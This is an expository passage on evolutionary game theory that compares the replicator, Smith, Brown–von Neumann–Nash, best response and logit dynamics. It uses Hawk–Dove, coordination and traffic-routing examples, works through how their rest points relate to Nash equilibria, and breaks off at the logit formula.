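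One argument proves both 3 and 4. Suppose that z is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium. Then some unused strategy i would earn more than the average at z. Payoffs change continuously with the state, so at all states close to z, i earns more than the average by at least some fixed positive amount c, and its share grows at rate c or faster. If a path on which i is present stayed close to z for ever, the share of i would grow exponentially without limit, which is impossible because i is rare near z. Every such path therefore eventually leaves the neighbourhood of z, so z is not stable and no interior path converges to it. This proves 4 because a path can converge only to a rest point.

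A rest point is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no absent strategy would have a positive growth rate when rare. Hofbauer and Sigmund call these growth rates transversal eigenvalues. Rare hawks entering the all-dove state multiply at rate 2 − 1 = 1, and rare doves entering the all-hawk state at rate 0 − (−2) = 2, so neither state is a Nash equilibrium.

For statement 5, suppose that everyone uses strategy i and that any other strategy would earn strictly less. By continuity, i still earns more than each alternative by at least some c > 0 when a few people use other strategies. As derived from imitation, ẋᵢ equals xᵢ times the sum of the terms xⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ), so it is at least cxᵢ(1 − xᵢ). The share of i therefore rises and converges to one.

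### Where the converses fail

The converse of each of the five statements is false. Two of the counterexamples come from the Hawk–Dove game, and the others come from a game about lifting a heavy load. In the lifting game, each of two people either lifts or stands aside. Each gets 1 if both lift and 0 otherwise. When a share x of the population lifts, lifters earn x on average and the others earn 0, so ẋ = x²(1 − x).

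| False claim | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Every rest point is a Nash equilibrium | All doves |
| At every Nash equilibrium, all strategies are present | Everyone lifts |
| Every Nash equilibrium is stable | Nobody lifts |
| Some interior path converges to every Nash equilibrium | Nobody lifts |
| Every asymptotically stable state is a strict Nash equilibrium | One third hawks |

If nobody lifts, a single lifter gains nothing, so the state is a Nash equilibrium. But once a few people lift, they occasionally meet one another and earn slightly more than everyone else. Their share then rises to one.

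When members of each population play only against members of other populations, a rest point of the replicator dynamic is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium, as Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019) explain in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*. This is why the state with one third hawks attracts a single population but not two populations that meet only each other.

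Statement 4 requires the path to converge. Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, state it for every limit point of an interior path, meaning any state the path keeps returning to, ever more closely. That is too strong. In some Rock–Paper–Scissors games, paths spiral outwards and keep returning ever closer to states in which everyone plays the same strategy, and these states are not Nash equilibria.

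An ESS is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic, but Taylor and Jonker found that the converse fails here as well. The payoffs in their example, to the row strategy, are:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **2** | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **3** | 1 | 4 | 3 |

All three strategies earn 86/35 when their shares are 15/35, 11/35 and 9/35, and this state is asymptotically stable but not an ESS. A small group made up of strategies 1 and 2 in the ratio 18 to 17 can enter and earn slightly more, on average, than the residents. But the group's users of strategy 2 earn more than its users of strategy 1 and multiply faster, so the ratio changes and the population spirals back to the rest point. The invasion could continue only if the more successful members shared their gains with the others to keep the ratio constant. The ESS test compares the group's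 average payoff with that of the residents, whereas under the replicator dynamic each strategy grows according to its own payoff.

### Adding mutation

The all-dove state is a rest point only because nobody ever tries anything new. Suppose that, besides reproducing or copying, each individual changes to the other strategy at a small rate m, by mutation or by experiment. Doves become hawks at rate m(1 − x) and hawks become doves at rate mx, so the equation becomes

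ẋ = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x) + m(1 − 2x).

In an all-dove population the share of hawks now rises at rate m, and in an all-hawk population it falls at rate m, so neither state is a rest point. The Nash equilibrium, x = 1/3, is not a rest point either. The selection term is zero there, but the mutation term is m/3 because doves outnumber hawks and more doves change into hawks than the reverse. Close to 1/3, selection pushes the share back at about 2/3 times its distance from 1/3, so the two forces balance at about (m/3)/(2/3) = m/2 above 1/3. With m = 0.01 the population rests at about 0.338, where doves earn about 0.0145 more than hawks. With m = 0.1 it rests at 0.370, and as m grows the rest point approaches 1/2, the share that mutation alone would produce.

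The size of this error has a general limit. Bauer and colleagues study the equation

ẋᵢ = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄) + M(cᵢ − xᵢ),

in which M is the overall mutation rate and cᵢ is the chance that a mutation leads to strategy i. The Hawk–Dove equation above has M = 2m and both chances equal to 1/2. At a rest point, xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄) equals M(xᵢ − cᵢ), which is less than Mxᵢ. Dividing by xᵢ shows that no strategy earns more than M above the average. With m = 0.01 the limit is 0.02, and doves in fact earn about 0.005 above the average. As M shrinks to zero, any state that the rest points approach must be a Nash equilibrium.

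Hofbauer and Sigmund use the same idea to prove that every game has a Nash equilibrium. They add a small constant inflow of every strategy to the replicator dynamic, so that the population always moves away from states in which a strategy is missing. A version of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a rest point with all strategies present. As the inflow shrinks to zero, some sequence of these rest points converges to a state, which must be a Nash equilibrium.

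Mutation can also remove genuine equilibria. In the lifting game the equation becomes ẋ = x²(1 − x) + m(1 − 2x), which is positive whenever half the population or less lift, so however small m is, there is no rest point near the state in which nobody lifts. With m = 0.01 the population settles at about 99 per cent lifters. Bauer and colleagues show, for several interacting populations, that a regular equilibrium, where the linear approximation to the replicator dynamic is not degenerate, cannot disappear in this way. The equilibrium in which nobody lifts is not regular, because the growth rate of rare lifters is zero.

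Sometimes the probabilities of mutating to each strategy determine which equilibrium the population approaches. In one of Bauer and colleagues' examples, two of a player's three strategies have identical payoffs, so any division between the two is compatible with equilibrium. However rare mutations are, the population ends up close to the division given by the probabilities of mutating to each.

The mutation term has a simple form because individuals mutate at a constant rate. If mutations happen at birth, types that reproduce faster also produce more mutants. If individuals give birth at rate b plus their payoff, and a fraction μ of newborns use the other strategy, mutation adds μ[(1 − x)(b + F_D) − x(b + F_H)] to the rate of change of the share of hawks, so the baseline b no longer cancels. When b is large compared with the payoffs, this term is close to the constant-rate form μb(1 − 2x),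 with m = μb. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) combines both kinds of mutation in one equation and lists uses of such models in population genetics, the evolution of language and behaviour in social networks.

Mutation introduces an error because people change strategy regardless of payoffs. Sandholm proves that if people mostly copy others but occasionally compare strategies directly and switch only to a better one, the false rest points disappear and the Nash equilibria stay where they are.

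## Direct comparison of two strategies: the Smith dynamic

The replicator dynamic has rest points that are not Nash equilibria because people who only copy one another can never discover a strategy that nobody uses. The Smith dynamic avoids this problem by changing one part of the copying rule, so that a person picks the alternative from a list of all strategies instead of observing what somebody else is doing. The person still compares the two payoffs and switches in proportion to the gain.

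### Drivers looking for cheaper routes

The dynamic comes from research on road traffic. It is named after Michael J. Smith, a mathematician at the University of York, not John Maynard Smith, the biologist who helped introduce the ESS. In *The Stability of a Dynamic Model of Traffic Assignment*, Smith (1984) modelled drivers who switch to lower-cost routes. Traffic researchers already had their own notion of equilibrium, the Wardrop equilibrium, in which nobody is on a route that costs more than another route between the same two places. If a driver's payoff is minus the cost of the route, this is the population version of Nash equilibrium.

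Smith and Mounce (2011), in *A splitting rate model of traffic re-routeing and traffic control*, explain that planners could use the model to check whether an equilibrium is stable, since traffic is unlikely to stay at an unstable one. If a network has several equilibria, the model predicts which one traffic will reach from a given starting point. It could also help planners work out whether a temporary change to the traffic signals would move drivers to a better equilibrium.

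Suppose that two routes join the same two places and that route 1 costs more today. In the model, the flow of vehicles that swaps to route 2 tomorrow is

k × (flow on route 1) × (cost of route 1 − cost of route 2),

where k is a small positive constant. For example, let a route cost 10 minutes plus a quarter of a minute for each vehicle per minute that uses it. With 60 vehicles per minute on route 1 and 40 on route 2, the costs are 25 and 20 minutes. If k = 0.01, then 3 vehicles per minute swap, and the flows become 57 and 43. If all 60 swapped instead, route 2 would cost 35 minutes the next day and route 1 only 10, and the traffic would rush back.

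Smith and Mounce describe this as only the simplest assumption. They say the number of drivers who will swap for a given cost difference is very uncertain, and there is much room for empirical studies.

Smith and Watling (2016), in *A route-swapping dynamical system and Lyapunov function for stochastic user equilibrium*, describe the model as a standard reference in evolutionary game theory, where it is known by Sandholm's name for it, the Smith dynamic. The model is now also used well outside road traffic. *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025) applies it to economies in which innovators and imitators coexist. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) uses it as the basis of a learning rule for computer programs that play games against each other. Each program shifts probability from one action to another in proportion to the difference between the two actions' average rewards. In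 two-player games with very small learning steps, the programs' mixed strategies follow the Smith dynamic.

### The protocol and the equation

In the notation of revision protocols, the switch rate from strategy i to strategy j is

ρᵢⱼ = [Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊.

The corresponding copying rule was xⱼ[Fⱼ − Fᵢ]₊. The factor xⱼ, the chance of running into somebody who uses j, has gone. (If people pick at random from a list of n strategies, each has a chance of 1/n. The usual equation leaves this factor out because it changes only the speed.) Putting the rates into the formula for the mean dynamic gives the Smith dynamic:

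ẋᵢ = (x₁[Fᵢ − F₁]₊ + … + xₙ[Fᵢ − Fₙ]₊) − xᵢ([F₁ − Fᵢ]₊ + … + [Fₙ − Fᵢ]₊).

The first bracket is the flow of people into i from strategies with lower payoffs, and the subtracted term is the flow out of i to strategies with higher payoffs.

Under the replicator dynamic, a strategy in use gains share exactly when its payoff exceeds the population average, but this is not true of the Smith dynamic. Suppose three strategies have payoffs 1, 0 and 2 and shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first strategy's payoff is above the average of 0.9, but its share falls under the Smith dynamic because it loses share to the third strategy at rate 0.5 and gains share from the second at rate 0.3.

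| Strategy | Payoff | Share | Rate of change, replicator | Rate of change, Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.27 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | +0.22 | +1.1 |

Strategy 1 earns slightly more than the average, so it grows under the replicator dynamic. Under the Smith dynamic, its users switch to strategy 3 at rate 1, a flow of 0.5, while users of strategy 2 switch to it at rate 1, a flow of 0.3, so its share falls. Whether a strategy with a middling payoff grows under the Smith dynamic depends on how many people use strategies that earn less and how many already use it.

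### Hawks and doves

In the Hawk–Dove game, a hawk earns 1 − 3x more than a dove. When the share of hawks x is below 1/3, only doves switch, at rate 1 − 3x. When x is above 1/3, only hawks switch, at rate 3x − 1. The equation therefore has two parts:

- ẋ = (1 − x)(1 − 3x) if x is at most 1/3;
- ẋ = x(1 − 3x) if x is at least 1/3.

The first expression is positive at every x below 1/3, including 0, and the second is negative at every x above 1/3, including 1. The only rest point is therefore the Nash equilibrium, x = 1/3.

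| Share of hawks | ẋ, Smith | ẋ, replicator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.0096 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.064 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 0.9 | −1.53 | −0.153 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 |

At x = 0.2 the Smith dynamic is five times as fast as the replicator dynamic, because a dove who copies others meets a hawk only one time in five, while a dove who compares strategies directly always considers playing hawk. The ratio grows without limit as hawks become rarer. If people sometimes picked their own strategy from the list, all the speeds in the Smith column would shrink by the same factor, so the pattern of the speeds is more informative than their size. When everyone plays the worse strategy, the Smith dynamic moves fastest, while the replicator dynamic does not move.

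Under the Smith dynamic, a population with no hawks reaches 30 per cent hawks after ½ ln 7, or about 0.97, time units. Under the replicator dynamic, the same population never gains any hawks, and one that starts with one hawk in a million takes about 16 time units to reach 30 per cent.

The formula changes at x = 1/3, which gives the curve a kink there. The population approaches the equilibrium at a rate of twice its distance when x is slightly below 1/3, but at a rate equal to its distance when x is slightly above. This is because doves switch below 1/3 and hawks switch above it, and there are twice as many doves as hawks at the equilibrium. The equation is still Lipschitz continuous, but a linear stability analysis at the equilibrium has to treat the two sides separately.

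### Why every rest point is a Nash equilibrium

Sandholm proves that the Smith dynamic has this property in every game. The only fact about the switch rates that the proof uses is that the rate from i to j is positive if j has a higher payoff than i, and zero otherwise.

Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of the Smith dynamic. Everyone already earns the highest payoff available, so nobody switches strategy and the shares stay constant.

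For the other direction, suppose that the shares are constant at some state.

1. Take a strategy j with the highest payoff of all, whether or not anyone uses it. No strategy pays more than j, so nobody leaves it.
2. The share of j is constant and nobody leaves j, so nobody can be arriving either.
3. Anyone on a strategy that pays less than j would switch to j at a positive rate. Since nobody arrives, nobody uses such a strategy.

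All strategies in use therefore pay as much as j, and the state is a Nash equilibrium.

This argument fails at step 3 for copying rules, because the rate of switching to j includes the factor xⱼ and so is zero when nobody uses j, however high j's payoff is. For example, hawk is the best strategy in an all-dove population, but doves who copy switch to it at rate 0, while doves who compare payoffs directly switch at rate 1.

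Sandholm's own proof continues down the ranking of payoffs. Users of the second-best strategy could leave only for a best strategy, and nobody is arriving there. So nobody leaves the second-best strategy, and because its share is constant, nobody arrives at it. The same reasoning applies to the third-best strategy and so on to the bottom, so nobody switches between any two strategies. This longer argument is useful when people cannot compare every pair of strategies, but unnecessary when they can, because step 3 is then sufficient.

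At a rest point of the Smith dynamic, no individual switches strategy. Under copying out of dissatisfaction, individuals keep switching at equilibrium, although the share using each strategy stays constant.

The Smith dynamic also satisfies positive correlation. A flow of people from i to j reduces the share of a strategy that pays Fᵢ and raises the share of one that pays Fⱼ by the same amount. The inner product of motion and payoffs is therefore the sum, over all pairs, of

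(flow from i to j) × (Fⱼ − Fᵢ).

People move only to strategies that pay more, so no term is negative, and the sum is positive if anybody moves. In the example with payoffs 1, 0 and 2, people move from strategy 1 to strategy 3 at rate 0.5 and gain 1 each, from 2 to 1 at rate 0.3 and gain 1 each, and from 2 to 3 at rate 0.6 and gain 2 each. The total is 0.5 + 0.3 + 1.2 = 2. The table gives the same total: −0.2 × 1 − 0.9 × 0 + 1.1 × 2 = 2.

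### Only the sign of the difference matters

Neither proof used the fact that the Smith rates are proportional to the payoff difference. They work for any rule under which people switch at a positive rate to strategies that pay more and never to others. If the rates are also Lipschitz continuous, Sandholm calls the result a pairwise comparison dynamic. The members of this family can differ greatly in speed. Let d be the gain from switching, and consider a Hawk–Dove population with 20 per cent hawks, where d = 0.4 for a dove:

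- With switch rate d, the share of hawks rises at rate 0.32.
- With switch rate d², it rises at rate 0.128.
- With switch rate d up to a maximum of 0.1, it rises at rate 0.08.

All three populations have a single rest point, at 1/3. The rates can also differ from one pair of strategies to another. If doves switched a hundred times more slowly than hawks for the same payoff advantage, the population would take much longer to gain hawks but would come to rest at the same point, because multiplying a switch rate by a positive number does not change its sign.

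This partly answers the worry Smith and Mounce raise, that nobody knows how many drivers will swap routes for a given saving. That number does not affect which traffic patterns are rest points, but it does affect how quickly traffic approaches them. Under the rule d², a Hawk–Dove population a small distance y below 1/3 needs about 1/(6y) time units to halve that distance, or about 17 when y is 0.01 and 170 when y is 0.001. Under the original rule, halving a small distance from below always takes about 0.35 time units.

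If people misjudge which of two strategies has the higher payoff, some switch to the worse one, and the rest points can move. Smith and Watling study a version of the route-swapping model in which drivers misperceive costs. Its rest points are stochastic user equilibria, where some drivers remain on higher-cost routes, and these equilibria approach the Wardrop equilibrium as the errors shrink.

### Combining imitation with direct comparison

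Most people probably copy others much of the time and occasionally consider an option for themselves. If people copy with intensity a and compare strategies directly with intensity b, the population follows C = aV + bW, where V is the dynamic under copying alone and W is the dynamic under direct comparison alone. The two terms add because the mean dynamic sums flows.

Sandholm's hybrid theorem proves that if V satisfies positive correlation, W satisfies both positive correlation and Nash stationarity, and a and b are positive, then C = aV + bW satisfies both conditions. For example, V can be the replicator dynamic and W the Smith dynamic, however small b is.

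The proof has to show that V and W cannot point in opposite directions and cancel. This follows from positive correlation, which makes each dynamic's inner product with the payoffs positive if the dynamic moves and zero if it does not. If V and W were nonzero and cancelled, one of the inner products would be negative.

- *At a Nash equilibrium*, positive correlation implies that V and W are both zero, so C is zero.
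- *At any other state*, W is not zero, because W satisfies Nash stationarity. So W·F is positive and V·F is at least zero. Then C·F = aV·F + bW·F is positive, and C cannot be zero.

So the rest points of C are exactly the Nash equilibria. The same sum shows that C·F is positive whenever C is nonzero, a property called positive correlation.

In the Hawk–Dove game, the combined equation below x = 1/3 is ẋ = (1 − x)(1 − 3x)(ax + b). In an all-dove population ẋ equals b, so hawks appear at once. If people copy with intensity a = 0.99 and compare directly with intensity b = 0.01, a population without hawks reaches 30 per cent hawks after about 6.5 time units. If b is only 0.0001, this takes about 11.3 time units. Making direct comparison a hundred times rarer less than doubles the time, because copying drives most of the growth once there are some hawks to copy. The final share of hawks is exactly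 1/3 in both cases, whereas random mutation shifted it.

The theorem needs the condition on V. The rule of comparing single contests, ẋ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), violates positive correlation when x is between 1/3 and 1/2. If people follow this rule and the Smith protocol with equal intensity, the two motions cancel at x = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, and the population rests there although doves earn more than hawks.

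Sandholm concludes that false rest points arise because people imitate exclusively, and not because they imitate at all.

### When people can compare only some strategies

Step 3 of the proof requires that users of every worse strategy can switch directly to the best one, which may not be possible in practice. Suppose that strategies 1, 2 and 3 have constant payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, that everyone uses strategy 1, and that nobody can switch directly from strategy 1 to strategy 3. They can switch only to strategy 2, which has a lower payoff, so everyone stays. This state is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium, because strategy 3 has a higher payoff. People could reach strategy 3 through strategy 2, but myopic people do not accept a lower payoff now for a higher one later.

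This rest point is more troublesome than those of the replicator dynamic. Under copying, a few hawks in an all-dove population are enough to move it away from rest. Here, a few people on strategy 3 change nothing, because users of strategy 1 cannot switch to strategy 3. The population can get stuck even if every strategy is in use at the start. If a third of the population starts on each strategy, those on strategy 2 leave for strategy 3 at rate 2 and for strategy 1 at rate 1, so two thirds of them end up on strategy 3 and one third on strategy 1. The population comes to rest with 4/9 of its members on strategy 1, earning half the payoff of strategy 3. Under the replicator dynamic, a path that starts with all strategies present can converge only to a Nash equilibrium.

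Sandholm's argument, which works down the ranking of payoffs, still holds in this setting because it requires only that people never switch to a strategy unless it has a higher payoff. It shows that nobody switches at a rest point, so the rest points are exactly the states in which nobody could gain by a switch available to them. Every Nash equilibrium is such a state, but there may be others.

#### Restrictions that do no harm

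Suppose that allowed switches go both ways and that a chain of allowed switches connects any two strategies. If all strategies are in use at a rest point, any two that people can compare must have equal payoffs, since otherwise users of the worse one would switch to the better one. Because the chains connect all strategies, all payoffs are then equal and the state is a Nash equilibrium. A false rest point can therefore occur only when an unused strategy interrupts a chain, as strategy 2 does above.

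Engineers face this problem when they use population games to divide a task among machines that communicate only with their neighbours. *Online Network-Constrained Dispatch of Distributed Generators in Radial Networks* (2020) considers how to share electricity production among generators. Under a replicator dynamic restricted to neighbours, a strategy that dies out never returns, and the communication network can break apart at that point. The paper instead uses a restricted Smith dynamic, under which an unused strategy can grow again if its payoff is higher than that of a neighbouring strategy in use. This would not help in the example with payoffs 1, 0 and 2, because the middle strategy has a lower payoff than strategy 1.

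The original traffic model also restricts drivers to switching between routes that join the same two places. This creates no rest points that are not equilibria, because drivers with different journeys belong to different populations and the equilibrium condition only compares routes within a population.

Smith and Mounce go further and restrict drivers to choices at single junctions. They do so in response to an objection by He and colleagues, who noticed in 2010 that swapping whole routes can disturb a part of the network that is already in balance. Suppose that a journey has two halves. Drivers can take road A or B in the first half and road C or D in the second. A and B take equally long, but C takes longer than D. Let the flows be:

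| Route | Vehicles per minute |
|---|---|
| A then C | 30 |
| A then D | 20 |
| B then C | 10 |
| B then D | 40 |

Roads A and B each carry 50 vehicles per minute. Drivers who use C want to change to D, but "A then D" and "B then D" are equally good improvements. If a tenth of the flow on each slow route moves to each fast one, 3 vehicles per minute move from "A then C" to "B then D", and 1 moves from "B then C" to "A then D". Road B then carries 52 and road A carries 48, although nobody had a reason to change roads in the first half of the journey.

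The objection concerns the path, since the rest points are still Wardrop equilibria. In Smith and Mounce's alternative, drivers apply the same rule separately at each junction, comparing the average cost of reaching the destination by each exit. This keeps the first half of the journey in balance. They show that in a network with no loops and a single destination, whenever traffic is not at equilibrium, some drivers at some junction are using an exit that is worse than another. Those drivers can therefore improve by comparing only the exits in front of them, whereas in the three-strategy example players can reach the better strategy only by first accepting a lower payoff.

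#### Costs of switching

A ban on switching is an extreme switching cost. Whether smaller costs also create false rest points depends on what the costs are for.

Barreiro-Gomez and Park (2025), in *Optimal Strategy Revision in Population Games*, assume that it is costly to switch quickly. A person who switches from i to j at rate ρ pays (q/2)ρ² per unit of time, where q measures how difficult this switch is, and expects to gain ρ(pⱼ − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the value of being on strategy i. The difference between gain and cost is largest at

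ρ = [pⱼ − pᵢ]₊ / q.

If people care only about the immediate future, pᵢ is the current payoff, and setting q = 1 gives the Smith protocol. Smith chose this rule for its simplicity, but it is also the best one for such people when they are penalized for changing quickly. Setting q = 1/xⱼ in the same formula makes a strategy harder to adopt when fewer people use it, and gives pairwise copying and hence the replicator dynamic. Barreiro-Gomez and Park represent a forbidden switch with an infinite q. For any finite q, a positive gain still produces a positive switch rate, so the penalty slows people down without creating false rest points.

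Gentile, Paccagnan and colleagues (2019), in *The Nash Equilibrium with Inertia in Population Games*, instead suppose that a person who moves from i to j pays a fixed fee cᵢⱼ once. They define an inertial Nash equilibrium as a state in which nobody would gain by switching after paying the fee. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, since fees only make switching less attractive, but usually many other states do too. In the example with payoffs 1, 0 and 2, a fee of 1 for moving from strategy 1 to strategy 3 cancels the gain, so the state with everyone on strategy 1 is an inertial Nash equilibrium.

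In one example from Gentile and colleagues, three actions pay 1.2 − x₁, 1.2 − x₂ and 1 − x₃. The only Nash equilibrium has shares 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and everyone earns 0.8. With the switching fees they choose, a region of inertial equilibria surrounds it. In another inertial equilibrium, much farther away, everyone plays action 2 and earns 0.2. Action 1 would pay 1.2, but switching to it costs 1, so no one gains by moving. Gentile and colleagues apply the idea to ride-hailing drivers in Hong Kong, who spend fuel and time when they move to a busier district. Drivers' earnings would differ persistently between districts even if no driver was making a mistake.

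#### Limits on the state of the population

Some recent models restrict the possible population states, as a regulator might by capping the number of people who use a strategy. *Hierarchical Decision-Making in Population Games* (2025) defines a Nash equilibrium within a set C of allowed states as a state x in C that satisfies the usual inequality, (y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0, for every y in C. These equilibria are the rest points of a best response dynamic confined to C, whereas the rest points of the Smith dynamic are the ordinary Nash equilibria. Suppose that at most a quarter of a Hawk–Dove population may be hawks. When the share of hawks is x = 1/4, the inequality becomes (y − 1/4)(1/4) ≤ 0, which holds for every allowed y, so the population can rest there. Hawks earn 1 and doves 3/4, but the cap prevents doves from switching.

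## Three other switching rules: average payoff, best response and noisy choice

Under the Smith protocol, a person compares one alternative with their current strategy. People could instead compare a strategy's payoff with the population average, which leads to the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamic. They could also look for the best strategy of all, which leads to the best response dynamic, or look for the best one and sometimes miss it, which leads to the logit dynamic. Nash proved in three different ways that every game has an equilibrium, and Hofbauer shows that each proof corresponds to one of these three rules.

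### Strategies that beat the average

Let kᵢ = [Fᵢ − F̄]₊ be the amount by which strategy i beats the population average, or zero if it does not. Under the BNN protocol, people switch to strategy i at rate kᵢ, whatever they are using now. If K is the sum of all the kᵢ, the mean dynamic is

ẋᵢ = kᵢ − xᵢK.

In the Hawk–Dove game with 20 per cent hawks, a hawk earns 1.2, a dove 0.8 and the average person 0.88. Only hawk beats the average, by 0.32, so the share of hawks rises at rate 0.32 − 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.256. For any x, the equation is:

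- ẋ = (1 − x)²(1 − 3x) if x is at most 1/3;
- ẋ = x²(1 − 3x) if x is at least 1/3.

At x = 0.2 the replicator dynamic has speed 0.064, the BNN dynamic 0.256 and the Smith dynamic 0.32, which is the sum of the other two. The Smith speed equals this sum at every state of a two-strategy game. A dove's gain from becoming a hawk is the hawk payoff minus the average payoff, plus the average payoff minus the dove payoff. Doves switch at a rate equal to the first difference under the BNN rule, the second under the replicator dynamic's copying rule, and the whole gain under the Smith rule.

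With more strategies, people following BNN can switch to a strategy with a lower payoff. If the payoffs are again 1, 0 and 2 and the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average payoff is 0.9. Strategy 1 beats the average by 0.1, so people on strategy 3 switch to it at rate 0.1 and halve their payoff. Strategy 1 still loses share overall, at rate 0.5, because its users switch to strategy 3 much faster.

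Another possible rule is for every above-average strategy to grow, at a rate that depends only on the current shares and on how far that strategy's payoff is above the average. Alós-Ferrer and Hofbauer (2022), in *Excess payoff dynamics in games*, prove that with three or more strategies, all in use, any continuous equation of this kind is the replicator dynamic, except that its speed may vary from state to state. The BNN dynamic differs because the outflow from each strategy depends on how well all the others are doing.

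### Why the rest points are the Nash equilibria

At a Nash equilibrium no strategy beats the average, so every kᵢ is zero and nothing changes.

At any other state some strategy earns more than the average, so K is positive. The average is a weighted mean of the payoffs of the strategies in use, so at least one strategy in use earns no more than the average. Nobody switches to that strategy, while its users leave at rate K. Its share falls, so the state is not a rest point.

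In an all-dove population, for example, doves leave at rate 1. The BNN dynamic also satisfies positive correlation. Sorin and Wan show that the inner product of motion and payoffs is the sum of the squares of the kᵢ, which is positive unless every kᵢ is zero. At x = 0.2 the sum is 0.32², or about 0.10.

### Nash's map

The proof above is essentially the one that Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, used to show that every finite game has an equilibrium. Nash worked with a list of players, each with a mixed strategy. For a single population, the argument uses a map that adds kᵢ to the share of each strategy and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

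new xᵢ = (xᵢ + kᵢ)/(1 + K).

Subtracting the old share gives a change of (kᵢ − xᵢK)/(1 + K). This is the right-hand side of the BNN equation divided by 1 + K, so the map leaves a state unchanged exactly when the BNN dynamic is at rest there. Nash observed that the least profitable strategy in use receives no addition, so its share shrinks unless K is zero, which happens only at an equilibrium. The map is continuous and takes the set of population states to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one state unchanged, and that state is an equilibrium.

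The map and the differential equation can behave differently away from equilibrium. From a hawk share of 0.2, the map overshoots the equilibrium of 1/3 to reach 0.394, then moves back to 0.368 and 0.354. Multiplying all payoffs by ten leaves the equilibrium unchanged, but the map then goes from 0.2 to 0.81, 0.06 and 0.89. Under the differential equation, larger payoffs only make the population follow the same path faster. Hofbauer notes that repeating Nash's map can produce chaos even with two strategies.

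The differential equation is older than the map. Brown (1949), in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, described several dynamical systems whose steady states solve a game, including versions for digital computers. Brown and von Neumann then used differential equations in *Solutions of Games by Differential Equations* (1950) to prove that two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss have a solution. Both works came out of the RAND Corporation, where Nash spent the summer of 1950 before submitting his 1951 paper that October. Hofbauer thinks Brown and von Neumann may have inspired Nash's proof. According to Sandholm, the equation was forgotten for forty years, until Brian Skyrms and others revived it in the 1990s.

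*Brown-von Neumann-Nash Dynamics* extends the result from a finite number of strategies to strategies that vary continuously, provided that payoffs are continuous.

### Choosing the best strategy

Under the BNN protocol, people switch more slowly as the gains shrink. *Excess Payoff Dynamics and Other Well-Behaved Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2005) shows why this slowing matters. If everyone's clock instead rang at rate 1, and people then always chose a strategy with probabilities proportional to the kᵢ, the probability of choosing hawk in the Hawk–Dove game would jump from one to zero at x = 1/3. This is because only hawk beats the average below that point, and only dove beats it above.

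With two strategies this is the best response dynamic, in which everyone who revises picks a strategy with the highest current payoff. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui formulated it for populations in 1991. It is mathematically equivalent to a continuous version of Brown's "fictitious play", in which players repeatedly choose the best reply to the average of their opponents' past choices. The equation is

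ẋ ∈ BR(x) − x,

where BR(x) is the set of all mixtures of the best-paying strategies. The symbol ∈ means "is one of", because several directions are possible when strategies tie. In the Hawk–Dove game, ẋ is 1 − x below 1/3 and −x above it. At 1/3 it can be anything from −1/3 to 2/3.

A population can stay at x if x belongs to BR(x), which means that every strategy in use is a best response to x. That is the definition of a Nash equilibrium, so the rest points are the Nash equilibria.

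When 20 per cent of the population are hawks, the share of hawks rises at rate 0.8. An all-dove population reaches the equilibrium share of 1/3 after about 0.41 time units and stops there, whereas under the Smith and BNN dynamics it would approach 1/3 without ever reaching it. People still revise their strategies at the equilibrium, and exactly one third of those who revise must choose hawk to keep the population there. They have no reason to choose in these proportions, since hawks and doves earn the same. But if too many choose hawk, the share rises above 1/3 and everyone who revises next chooses dove.

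#### When the path is not unique

This self-correction fails in a coordination game, in which people do best by matching each other. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) uses a game in which two people get 2 each if they both choose strategy 1, 1 each if they both choose strategy 2, and nothing if they choose differently. If a share x of people use strategy 1, it earns 2x and strategy 2 earns 1 − x, so the Nash equilibria are x = 0, x = 1/3 and x = 1.

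If the population starts at exactly 1/3, the equation allows it to stay there forever, head straight for 0 or 1, or wait for any length of time and then leave. The state is a rest point only in the sense that staying there is one solution.

Small differences between starting points near 1/3 also matter far more than under a continuous rule. After one time unit, a population that starts at 0.333 is at about 0.12, while one that starts at 0.334 is at about 0.75. Under the Smith dynamic they would be at about 0.332 and 0.338. They would still end up far apart eventually, but a small error in measuring the starting point would have little effect on a short-term forecast.

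#### When people see only a sample

The best response dynamic settles at a Nash equilibrium only if people also have accurate information about payoffs. Osawa describes a variant, due to Daisuke Oyama and colleagues, in which people observe the strategies of k random members of the population and choose the best reply to that sample. In the Hawk–Dove game with k = 1, someone who sees a hawk chooses dove and someone who sees a dove chooses hawk. The equation is then ẋ = 1 − 2x, and the population settles at half hawks.

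With k = 2, people choose hawk only if they see two doves, and the share of hawks settles at 0.382. With k = 4, they choose hawk if they see at most one hawk, and the share settles at 0.428. A larger sample can therefore leave the population further from the equilibrium. The best reply changes at one third hawks, and a sample of four cannot have exactly that proportion.

### Noisy choice

The logit dynamic replaces the jump in the best response rule with a smooth curve. When a person's clock rings, they choose strategy i with probability

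Pᵢ = exp(Fᵢ/η) / (exp(F₁/η) + … + exp(Fₙ/η)),

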